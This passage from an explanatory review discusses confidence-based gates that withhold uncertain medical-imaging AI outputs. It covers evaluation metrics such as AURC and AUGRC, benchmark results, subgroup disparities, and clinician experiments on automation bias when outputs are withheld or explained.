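An error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC, and one in tenth place adds 0.010. Moving an error from first to second place lowers the AURC by 0.100, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011.

Traub and colleagues found the same problem with real networks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, one method had a worse AURC than another even though it was more accurate and ranked its errors better. The difference came from a few of its 446 errors, which it made with high confidence on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A few labelling mistakes in a test set can therefore determine which gate appears better.

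### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues propose using generalized risk, which is the number of errors shown divided by the total number of cases, including the withheld ones. Model X's generalized risk is 10% as soon as the gate shows its first output, stays there until the ninth, and ends at 30%. Model Y's starts at zero and ends at 40%. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), with straight lines between the points, is 0.115 for model X and 0.170 for model Y, so model X is now correctly ranked as better.

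A confident error still adds more to the AUGRC than an unsure one, because the gate shows it at more thresholds. But the weight changes evenly with rank, so with ten cases, moving an error down one place in the confidence ranking always lowers the AUGRC by 0.01.

Traub and colleagues also show that the AUGRC depends on only two numbers, the accuracy acc and the failure-detection AUROC A:

AUGRC = (1 − A)·acc·(1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

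The AUGRC is half the probability that, for two cases picked at random, the model got both wrong, or got only one wrong and gave that one the higher confidence score. Better accuracy and better ranking both lower it.

The model that read the 1,000 invented X-rays had an accuracy of 0.925. If its confidence score has an A of 0.8, the AUGRC is:

0.2 × 0.925 × 0.075 + ½ × 0.075² = 0.0139 + 0.0028 = 0.0167

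Averaged over all levels of coverage, 1.7% of cases end in a silent failure. A random score has an A of 0.5 and an AUGRC of 0.0375. Even a perfect score has an AUGRC of 0.0028, because the average includes thresholds so loose that the gate must show some errors.

The formula can also be used to compare improving the gate with improving the model. Raising A from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower the AUGRC to 0.0098. Raising the accuracy from 92.5% to 95% while keeping A at 0.8 would lower it nearly as much, to 0.0108.

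When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. But both measures average over every threshold, including ones no hospital would use. If a hospital intends to show at least 70% of outputs, performance at 10% coverage is irrelevant. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area under only the relevant part of the curve.

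### Why detecting unfamiliar images is a different test

A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can still be poor at finding errors. In the invented example, 100 of the 1,000 X-rays came from a new scanner. The model got 30 of those wrong, along with 45 of the other 900. A detector that recognised every X-ray from the new scanner would have a detection AUROC of 1. To find its failure-detection AUROC, compare a random correct prediction with a random wrong one:

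- The correct one comes from a familiar scanner and the wrong one from the new scanner in 855/925 × 30/75 = 37% of pairs. The detector ranks these correctly.
- Both come from the same kind of scanner in 58% of pairs. The detector gives them equal scores, and a tie counts as half.

The failure-detection AUROC is therefore 0.37 + 0.29 = 0.66. If the 100 unfamiliar X-rays had instead shown a disease missing from the model's list, the model would have got all 100 wrong and the same detector would have scored 0.84. The detector recognises unfamiliar images equally well in both cases, although its value to a hospital differs.

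In segmentation, a model outlines a structure such as an organ or tumour. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* ranked the Mahalanobis distance first at detecting unfamiliar scans on most datasets, but this distance wasn't among the best methods for detecting bad outlines. The best method for that had several networks outline the same structure and measured the overlap with the Dice score, which is 0 when two outlines don't overlap and 1 when they are identical. However, on one kidney scan, all the networks outlined the same wrong region, so their agreement hid the error.

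### Benchmarks against softmax confidence

Three benchmarks compared many confidence scores on the task of detecting errors, and none found a score that reliably beat the maximum softmax probability.

The 2022 test by Bernhardt and colleagues involved no deliberate shift. Every medical dataset had a failure-detection AUROC above 0.75, so the scores were useful. But a gate that withheld 20% of correct predictions still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. The result was the same with two other network designs. Ensembles made the predictions more accurate but didn't consistently rank the errors better.

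Jaeger and colleagues extended the comparison to shifted images, mostly everyday and wildlife photographs. Softmax probabilities, from a single prediction or Monte Carlo dropout, were best or close to best on ordinary test images and under every kind of covariate shift. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar images did best only when the new classes had little in common with the training data.

The benchmark also showed why a test should measure both how many errors the model makes and how well the gate catches them. ConfidNet, which trains a second network to estimate the probability of the correct label, had a better failure-detection AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on two sets of photographs. But dropout made the model more accurate, and it did better when accuracy and failure detection were measured together.

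Softmax confidence can perform poorly as a baseline because of rounding. Computers often store probabilities with limited precision and round a value such as 0.99999999 up to 1, so the gate can't rank the most confident predictions. For one accurate network, standard 32-bit precision caused rounding errors on 82% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the failure-detection AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. A new method could therefore appear to beat softmax confidence only because the softmax scores were rounded.

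On the biomedical tasks that Bungert and Kobelke tested in 2023, the softmax probability averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs was the best score overall, but it couldn't compensate for some of the shifts:

| Task | Change in the images | AURC without the change | AURC with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Another source of X-rays | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Skin lesions | Types of lesion absent from training | 0.5% | 49.3% |
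| Cell microscopy | New experimental batches | 12.6% | 31.8% |
| Lung nodules on CT | Nodules with a different appearance | 5.8% | 11.5% |

For the unfamiliar skin lesions, about half of the shown outputs were wrong on average over all thresholds. The model had only two labels, benign and malignant, so its shown outputs were about as reliable as random guesses. Even with the best of the nine scores, the average error rate was 45.5%.

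The best choice of score could also change within one kind of shift. One score outperformed all the others when the new skin images came from a New York clinic, but did poorly when they came from a Barcelona clinic. On chest X-rays, Monte Carlo dropout helped when the researchers brightened the images and hurt when they darkened them. A good result at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a score will work at the next.

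All three benchmarks predate AUGRC, and two relied on AURC, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of metric. When Traub and colleagues recalculated the results of Jaeger's benchmark with AUGRC, there was still no score that consistently beat softmax confidence, although Monte Carlo dropout improved it in most settings.

### When withholding more makes the results worse

A gate should become more reliable as it withholds more uncertain outputs. *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (Srivastava, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports cases where it became less reliable. The researchers trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs from the United States and tested it on photographs from India, where the patients and cameras were different.

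Without a gate, the model separated diseased from healthy eyes with an AUROC of 0.94. This fell to 0.91 when the gate withheld the least certain half of the outputs and to 0.82 when it withheld 70%.

The cause was confident false positives. The model's confidence depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased". Some images of healthy Indian eyes fell far on the diseased side, so the model gave them higher confidence than many of its correct answers. Its confidence was usually low when it missed a disease, and the gate withheld most of those errors. As the gate became stricter, the confident false positives made up a growing share of the answers it let through.

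The effect on accuracy was milder. Averaged over all rates of withholding, the model was right 90% of the time, compared with 86% with no gate. The gate still helped by that measure, but less than on American photographs, where accuracy rose from 89% to 95%.

More sophisticated training didn't fix the problem. Srivastava and colleagues tried a model also trained on unlabelled American and Indian photographs. Its AUROC was 0.95 without a gate but averaged 0.82 over all rates of withholding. The extra training had made the model's features differ more between the two countries than between healthy and diseased eyes. Adding Monte Carlo dropout didn't prevent the drop either.

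They found similar failures with chest X-rays. Some combinations of other training methods and confidence scores fixed the failures and typically improved performance by 10%. A hospital would need to check its own model for this problem by plotting accuracy against the share of outputs withheld, using the hospital's own diagnosed cases.

### CANARY and DEGRE

Two methods published in 2026 report improvements over the standard scores. CANARY, from Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, keeps the softmax probability and adds information that it leaves out:

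1. Take the features of the training images that the network classified correctly, and remove the 512 directions in which they vary most. These directions mainly separate the classes, which the softmax probability already reflects.
2. For a new image, measure the distance between its remaining features and those of the 100th-nearest training image in the predicted class.
3. Compare the softmax probability and the distance with those of correctly classified validation images. This gives two percentiles, p₁ for confidence and p₂ for typicality. An image farther from its class than 99% of the validation images has a p₂ of 1%.
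4. Combine them: score = w·log p₁ + (1 − w)·log p₂. The weight w is the one that ranks errors best on ordinary validation images.

Suppose p₁ is 50% and p₂ is 1%. When w is 0.95, the low typicality has the same effect as lowering p₁ from 50% to 41% for an image of average typicality. When w is 0.70, it has the same effect as lowering p₁ to 9%. Shin and Kim found that the best w was 0.95 for networks whose softmax confidence already ranked errors well, and 0.70 for the network whose confidence ranked them worst.

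Five networks, each tested on 77 kinds of shifted photographs, gave 385 comparisons. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of them, and the three losses were negligible. SIRC, an earlier method that also lowers confidence on unusual inputs, matched or beat softmax confidence in 289.

The gains were consistent but small. For one network, the average failure-detection AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545. For the network that improved most in the main comparison, the AUROC rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406 and the AUGRC fell from 0.1553 to 0.1533. This drop in AUGRC means about two fewer silent failures per 1,000 cases, averaged over all thresholds.

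CANARY can't catch an image that looks like a typical member of the wrong class, such as a malignant lesion with every feature of a benign one. Shin and Kim used only ordinary photographs and left medical images to future work.

*DEGRE* (Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether an ensemble's answer is right from the ensemble's average confidence and the disagreement between its members. On 12 datasets of MRI, X-ray and CT images, DEGRE lowered the AURC by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble.

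This is a far larger improvement than CANARY's, but a 68% lower AURC doesn't mean 68% fewer silent failures. Suppose a model makes one error in ten predictions, and a new gate moves that error from first to fifth in its ranking. The AURC falls by 71% and the AUGRC by 42%, yet the gate still shows the error if it shows five or more outputs. DEGRE also learns from the ensemble's mistakes, so it could lose some of its advantage at a hospital where the ensemble makes different mistakes.

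CANARY shows that a carefully combined score can improve on softmax confidence with little risk of doing worse, at least on photographs. The older benchmarks are still a good reason to compare any new method with softmax confidence.

### Missed disease among confident outputs

A gate can raise accuracy and still let through many dangerous errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026), Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues trained five networks to tell normal from abnormal images of the digestive tract. The 837 training and validation images all had the same resolution. The 5,909 test images had other resolutions, and probably also came from different equipment and showed different parts of the body.

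Without a gate, the ensemble was right on 68.3% of the test images. When the gate showed only the 25% with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose to 85.2%. Specificity among the shown images was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61.1%, so the model labelled 39% of the abnormal images as normal. (Sensitivity without the gate was even lower; Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues give both 41.7% and 46.1%.)

These percentages imply roughly the following results for the 1,477 shown images:

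| | Model's output: abnormal | Model's output: normal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal images | 321 | 204 |
| Normal images | 14 | 938 |

Nearly all the remaining errors were missed abnormalities, and about 18% of the "normal" outputs were wrong. These numbers don't support Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues' interpretation that the gate reliably identifies normal cases. A smaller share of "normal" outputs would be wrong in a clinic where a smaller share of images are abnormal. But if the model performed the same way there, it would still miss 39% of the abnormal images whose outputs weren't withheld.

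Testing on familiar images would have hidden the problem. When the researchers split the images at random, so that training and test images had the same mix of resolutions, the most confident 25% of predictions were all correct. The random split also gave the model more varied training images, so the change in resolution may not explain the whole difference.

The gate was more likely to withhold outputs for some conditions than for others. Average entropy was 0.08 for severe inflammation of the oesophagus, 0.32 for polyps and about 0.5 for mild ulcerative colitis. Sending subtle cases to a specialist is sensible, but the accuracy of the shown outputs then mostly reflects the conditions that are easiest to see.

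### Small liver tumours

An average can also improve because the gate withholds nearly all outputs for one kind of patient. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three models to outline liver tumours on CT scans of 103 patients. They tested the models on two other collections of scans. The larger, LiTS, had 118 patients with tumours.

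Without a gate, the convolutional model's average Dice score on LiTS was 0.37. The gate used the model's average confidence inside its own outline:

| Coverage | Average Dice score | Outlines that missed the tumour completely |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37 | 28.8% |
| 70% | 0.52 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0% |

At 70% coverage, the 35 withheld patients had a median tumour volume of 1.9 mL, compared with 27 mL for the others. The withheld outlines had an average Dice score of 0.01, so withholding them was correct. But the gate mostly removed patients with small tumours, so the higher average among the remaining patients is weak evidence of how the model would perform on small tumours. The model had seen very few of these in training, where only 1.9% of patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 31.4% of LiTS patients.

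A much simpler rule, withholding only the results where the model drew no outline, achieved part of the improvement. It withheld the results for 22 of the LiTS patients and raised the average Dice score to 0.45. Ranking by confidence improved on this only when the gate withheld more than about 20% of cases. Confidence was also better than the size of the predicted tumour at identifying bad outlines.

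Kutlu and colleagues then tested whether a threshold chosen on one collection would work on the other. They chose confidence thresholds that would show 70% or 50% of cases in the smaller collection, which had only 15 patients, and applied them to LiTS. Two of the models showed 8 to 13 percentage points more cases than intended. The third, a transformer, showed only 40.7% of cases instead of 70%, so a hospital that relied on this threshold would have had to outline about twice as many tumours by hand as planned. The transformer was also the most confident when wrong. In cases where it missed the tumour completely, its highest predicted probability averaged 0.98.

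### Gaps between groups of patients

A gate can improve the overall error rate while raising it for one group. In an invented example, 800 patients have an ordinary X-ray and 200 have one from a portable machine. The model relies partly on the portable machine's mark, so it makes confident errors on some of the 200. The gate withholds 20% of the outputs for each group:

| | Patients | Errors without a gate | Outputs shown | Errors shown | Selective risk |
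|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 800 | 40 (5%) | 640 | 8 | 1.25% |
| Portable machine | 200 | 40 (20%) | 160 | 36 | 22.5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 800 | 44 | 5.5% |

The gate lowers the overall error rate from 8% to 5.5%. For patients with a portable X-ray, it raises the rate from 20% to 22.5%, because it withholds their uncertain but mostly correct outputs and shows the confident errors. Their error rate rises from 4 times the other group's rate to 18 times.

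Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that withholding more outputs tended to widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups. They tested this on five collections of images and text, including chest X-rays. The gaps widened especially when a model relied on a shortcut, and withholding sometimes made accuracy worse for a group. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, withholding uncertain outputs improved the results for all groups. This suggests that developers should reduce the gaps in the model before they add a gate.

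Groups can also differ in how often they get an output. The image-quality gate at the German diabetes hospital rejected older patients more often, and error rates among shown outputs wouldn't have revealed this. A test therefore needs to report coverage for each group as well as errors.

### A test protocol

A developer or hospital could test a gate in these steps:

1. **Use cases from hospitals that supplied no training data.** They should include different equipment, and diseases should be about as common as in practice. One outside hospital is the minimum, since the same score did well at one skin clinic and badly at another.
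2. **Fix the model, the score and the threshold first.** If the testers adjust the threshold after seeing the new results, they will overestimate how well it transfers. They should report the coverage they intended and the coverage they got.
3. **Compare the gate with softmax confidence at the same coverage.** In the worked example with 1,000 X-rays, adding an OOD gate reduced the errors shown from 30 to 18, but it also withheld 60 more outputs. If withholding the 260 least confident predictions would have left 21 errors, the OOD score deserves credit for only 3 of the 12. The comparison should use 64-bit probabilities. A test of this kind at three hospitals found that saliency maps added almost nothing to confidence in detecting wrong flags.
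4. **Count missed disease and false alarms separately.** Each count should appear as a share of the outputs shown and as a share of all cases. The testers should also report how often a "normal" output that passes the gate is wrong.
5. **Repeat the counts for each group.** Useful groups include age, sex, type of scanner, kind of disease and size of tumour. Small groups need confidence limits, because a few dozen shown outputs can contain no errors by chance.
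6. **Have clinicians read the withheld cases.** Their errors belong in the total, and they may read a case differently when they know that the gate withheld it.

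## What clinicians do when an output is withheld

Most estimates of how well a gate works alongside a doctor come from simulations on past cases. Researchers use the model's answer where the gate would have shown it and the doctor's original answer everywhere else. They tested CoDoC and decision referral in German mammography this way. But the doctors gave their original answers without a model, so the researchers are assuming that people who learn that a model has abstained will decide as if there were no model. Experiments with clinicians and volunteers suggest that this assumption is often wrong.

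### The break-even point

In the worked example with 1,000 X-rays, the two gates withheld 260 outputs, of which 57 were wrong, and let 18 errors through. If a radiologist reads the withheld cases and gets a share r of them wrong, the total number of errors is:

total errors = 18 + 260 × r

Without a gate, a radiologist who accepted every output would end up with the model's 75 errors, so the gates help only if r is below the 22% given earlier:

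| Radiologist's error rate on withheld cases | Errors on withheld cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 44 |
| 17% | 44 | 62 |
| 22% | 57 | 75 |
| 24% | 62 | 80 |

Withholding outputs reduces errors only if clinicians' error rate on the withheld cases is lower than the model's. The more precisely a gate picks out the model's errors, the higher the clinicians' error rate can be before withholding stops helping.

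A radiologist's usual error rate is too low a value for r, because people tend to struggle with the same cases as the model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians working without AI chose the right treatment 76% of the time on decisions where a model's prediction was mostly accurate, but only 62% of the time where it was mostly wrong. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, which studied a precancerous condition of the oesophagus, found a similar overlap. When wrong AI guidance led examiners to abandon a correct decision, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessment was often unstable.

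### An experiment with a nearly perfect gate

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians behave as the simulations assume. They recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The clinicians read descriptions of 45 real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians had to make three decisions for every patient.

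An AI model gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so that they could study the effect of withholding separately from the quality of the gate. Their gate withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and about 90% of those were wrong, compared with only 22% of the withheld outputs in the X-ray example.

Each clinician assessed nine patients:

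1. The first three came without any AI predictions, to measure how well the clinician did alone.
2. The researchers then introduced the model and randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all its predictions and 134 to use the version with the gate.
3. Three of the remaining six patients had at least one prediction from the group of 28. Clinicians with the gate saw the message "the model defers to you" in its place, next to the model's scores for the other causes.

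Clinicians in the gate group couldn't continue until they had confirmed that the message meant the model had given no assessment either way and that they should make their own.

These are the results for the 28 predictions. The false positive rate is the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians treated or diagnosed anyway, and the false negative rate is the share of patients with it whom they missed.

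| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment false positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment false negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnostic false positive rate | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Diagnostic false negative rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is an example of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the patients who needed it, a statistically significant increase from 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory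 failure.

The other results are more favourable to the gate. The 7-point gap in treatment accuracy between withheld predictions and no AI wasn't statistically significant, and diagnostic accuracy, the registered main outcome, recovered almost completely. However, the diagnostic errors shifted in the same direction as the treatment errors, with fewer false positives and more false negatives than without AI. Neither change was significant by itself, but both are consistent with clinicians taking the message as a hint that the condition was absent.

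A 7-point loss would be enough to cancel the benefit of the gates in the X-ray example. If a radiologist would normally get 17% of the withheld cases wrong, the gates reduce total errors from 75 to 62. If the message raises that rate to 24%, the total is 80, which is more than the 75 errors without the gates.

The comparison with no AI is less certain because every clinician assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later decisions. A general drift towards undertreatment is an unlikely explanation, because the false negative rate for the 107 predictions that both groups could see was slightly lower with AI than without it.

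### When the clinician sees every output

The break-even point of 22% assumes that the radiologist accepts whatever the gate shows. In Jabbour's experiment, the model influenced clinicians, but they made every decision themselves. Withholding a prediction then prevents some harm if the prediction is wrong and removes some help if it is correct.

The experiment gives a rough idea of both effects. Seeing mostly wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points, from 62% to 50%. Seeing mostly correct ones raised it by 5 points, from 76% to 81%. If the same figures applied to the 260 withheld X-rays, and the message itself had no effect, the gates would:

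- prevent 57 × 0.12 = 7 errors by withholding wrong outputs
- cause 203 × 0.05 = 10 errors by withholding correct outputs

Withholding would then do slightly more harm than good. With these figures, it helps only if more than 29% (5 ÷ 17) of the withheld outputs are wrong. The figures come from a different task, and a correct output might help more or less on a difficult X-ray. But the calculation shows why results from a gate for which only one in ten withheld predictions was correct can't be assumed to apply to an ordinary gate.

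### Possible reasons for the undertreatment

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or they may have been subject to availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely if it comes to mind easily. A high score for heart failure could make that diagnosis more prominent than pneumonia, for which the screen showed no score. The experiment couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

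The message also made patients seem harder to treat. On a four-point scale, the average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with some withheld.

Experience with AI may make a difference. The researchers compared 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool in their work with 181 who hadn't:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
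| Treatment accuracy, experienced | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Treatment accuracy, inexperienced | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| False negative rate, experienced | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| False negative rate, inexperienced | 30% | 43% | 43% |

The clinicians with AI experience behaved almost as assumed in the simulations. But this analysis was exploratory, the groups were too small for a formal comparison, and the researchers didn't test the differences for statistical significance. These clinicians were also older and more likely to be men and physicians, so their experience with AI may not explain their behavior.

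A second exploratory comparison found no sign that longer medical training protects against undertreatment. When the gate withheld predictions, the false negative rate rose by 11 points among physicians and by 10 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter.

Clinicians made all these decisions about written cases in an online survey that took about 20 minutes, so no patients were at risk. In a real hospital, they might check more carefully or have less time to check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but seemed to make people follow wrong AI output more closely.

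### A task where the message helped

A message about deferral can also make people more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 online volunteers whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a gate had deferred. The researchers chose photographs so that the model was right about exactly half, and varied what people saw with each one.

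The table gives the volunteers' accuracy. The figures for "prediction shown" follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report:

| | No mention of deferral | Told that the model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | About 56% | About 59% |

People did better when they were told that the model had deferred, but worse when they were shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think being told about the deferral may have led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each photograph.

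Seeing the prediction hurt accuracy because it had more influence when it was wrong. Without a mention of deferral, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People who saw no prediction agreed with the model on 70% of the photographs it got right, but only 45% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more answers. People were also more easily influenced when unsure of their own answer, which is probably common in deferred cases.

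The results may differ because the models had different numbers of outputs. The wildlife model answered a single question, so when the gate hid its prediction, users had no other model output to consider. In the hospital experiment, a clinician might see scores for heart failure and COPD but not for pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues argue that findings from tasks with one output don't transfer directly to tasks with several.

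The experiments also differed in the people, the task and the consequences of a mistake, so the number of outputs may not explain their different results. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their result to hold across other datasets, uses and levels of expertise. A direct test would withhold one prediction from some clinicians and all the predictions for the same patient from others. If partial withholding is the problem, withholding all of a patient's predictions would avoid it, but a model that checks for many diseases might then show very little.

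### Explanations as an alternative to withholding

A system could instead show an explanation with every prediction and rely on clinicians to reject bad predictions. Much the same team had already tested this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 clinicians to see a model's predictions for patients with respiratory failure, with or without image-based explanations. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one.

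Clinicians working without AI had a diagnostic accuracy of 73.0%. The predictions changed it by this many percentage points:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and this improvement wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

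The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw them still followed the model too often. A gate trained to recognise poor explanations might have withheld those predictions.

The type of explanation may matter. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with better decisions and better opinions of the system. Feature attributions, such as saliency maps, more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers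 describe the evidence as methodologically fragile.

Written explanations from language models have had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats:

| Format | Gain in accuracy over working alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
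|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. For the list, the last column counts only the first diagnosis.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct a model's errors. The last column gives little support for that, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a brief answer. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but not when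 they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

The radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses were the most likely to follow a wrong first suggestion, so listing alternatives may not be a safe way for a gate to present an uncertain answer.

### Showing confidence

Another option is to show a doubtful prediction with a measure of its uncertainty. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists who checked whether photographs of pills matched a prescription. Half saw only the AI's assessment of the pills, and the other half also saw a chart of its uncertainty. Each pharmacist did 100 checks with AI and 100 without.

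The table shows how often they made the right decision:

| | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI correctly rejects | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI wrongly approves | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI correctly approves | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI wrongly rejects | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty chart protected pharmacists from advice to approve the wrong pills. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, for a total of 30 decisions per group, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two correct decisions (23 against 25). Over all 100 checks, pharmacists who saw the chart made the correct decision slightly less often than those who didn't (93.1% against 94.2%), because they rejected more of the right pills.

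A larger trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit from simpler signals. The researchers gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, the average rating from three other language models, shown as a number with a green, amber or red light. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

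The rating resembles a gate's score, except that the physician still sees the recommendation when the score is low. Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. It also can't show whether a warning works better than a gate, because the system didn't withhold doubtful recommendations from any group.

Confidence figures don't always protect people from a poor model's errors. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, first with heatmaps and then with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved participants' accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

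### What the message should say

Bondi and colleagues compared messages with different content and found that people were most accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it predicted. Adding the prediction, as in "the model deferred, but predicts no animal", removed most of the benefit. Neither experiment on deferral compared different wordings of the same message.

When a gate withholds only some findings, the message could be as explicit as "Pneumonia: not assessed by the AI. Please check for it." This would address the misunderstanding that Jabbour and colleagues suspect, but they did not test such a message. Their clinicians had already confirmed the correct meaning of a withheld prediction before they saw one, so clearer wording may not be enough. If the problem is that the visible scores draw attention to other diagnoses, rewording the message would do little,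 and hiding those scores until the clinician has recorded an opinion might work better.

### What training might change

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training could reduce undertreatment by teaching clinicians to keep considering a condition after the model defers. The results for clinicians with AI experience are encouraging, but participants received no training beyond a short introduction and the question about the message.

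General training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, and those who received them without the errors scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the bias without eliminating it. It also didn't test how physicians respond when advice is withheld.

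Training and wording could also affect which cases a gate should withhold. If developers train a learning-to-defer gate on answers that clinicians gave without AI, and the deferral message makes clinicians miss more disease, its estimate of their accuracy on deferred cases will be too high. A hospital could correct for this by setting the gate with new answers from clinicians who have seen the message.
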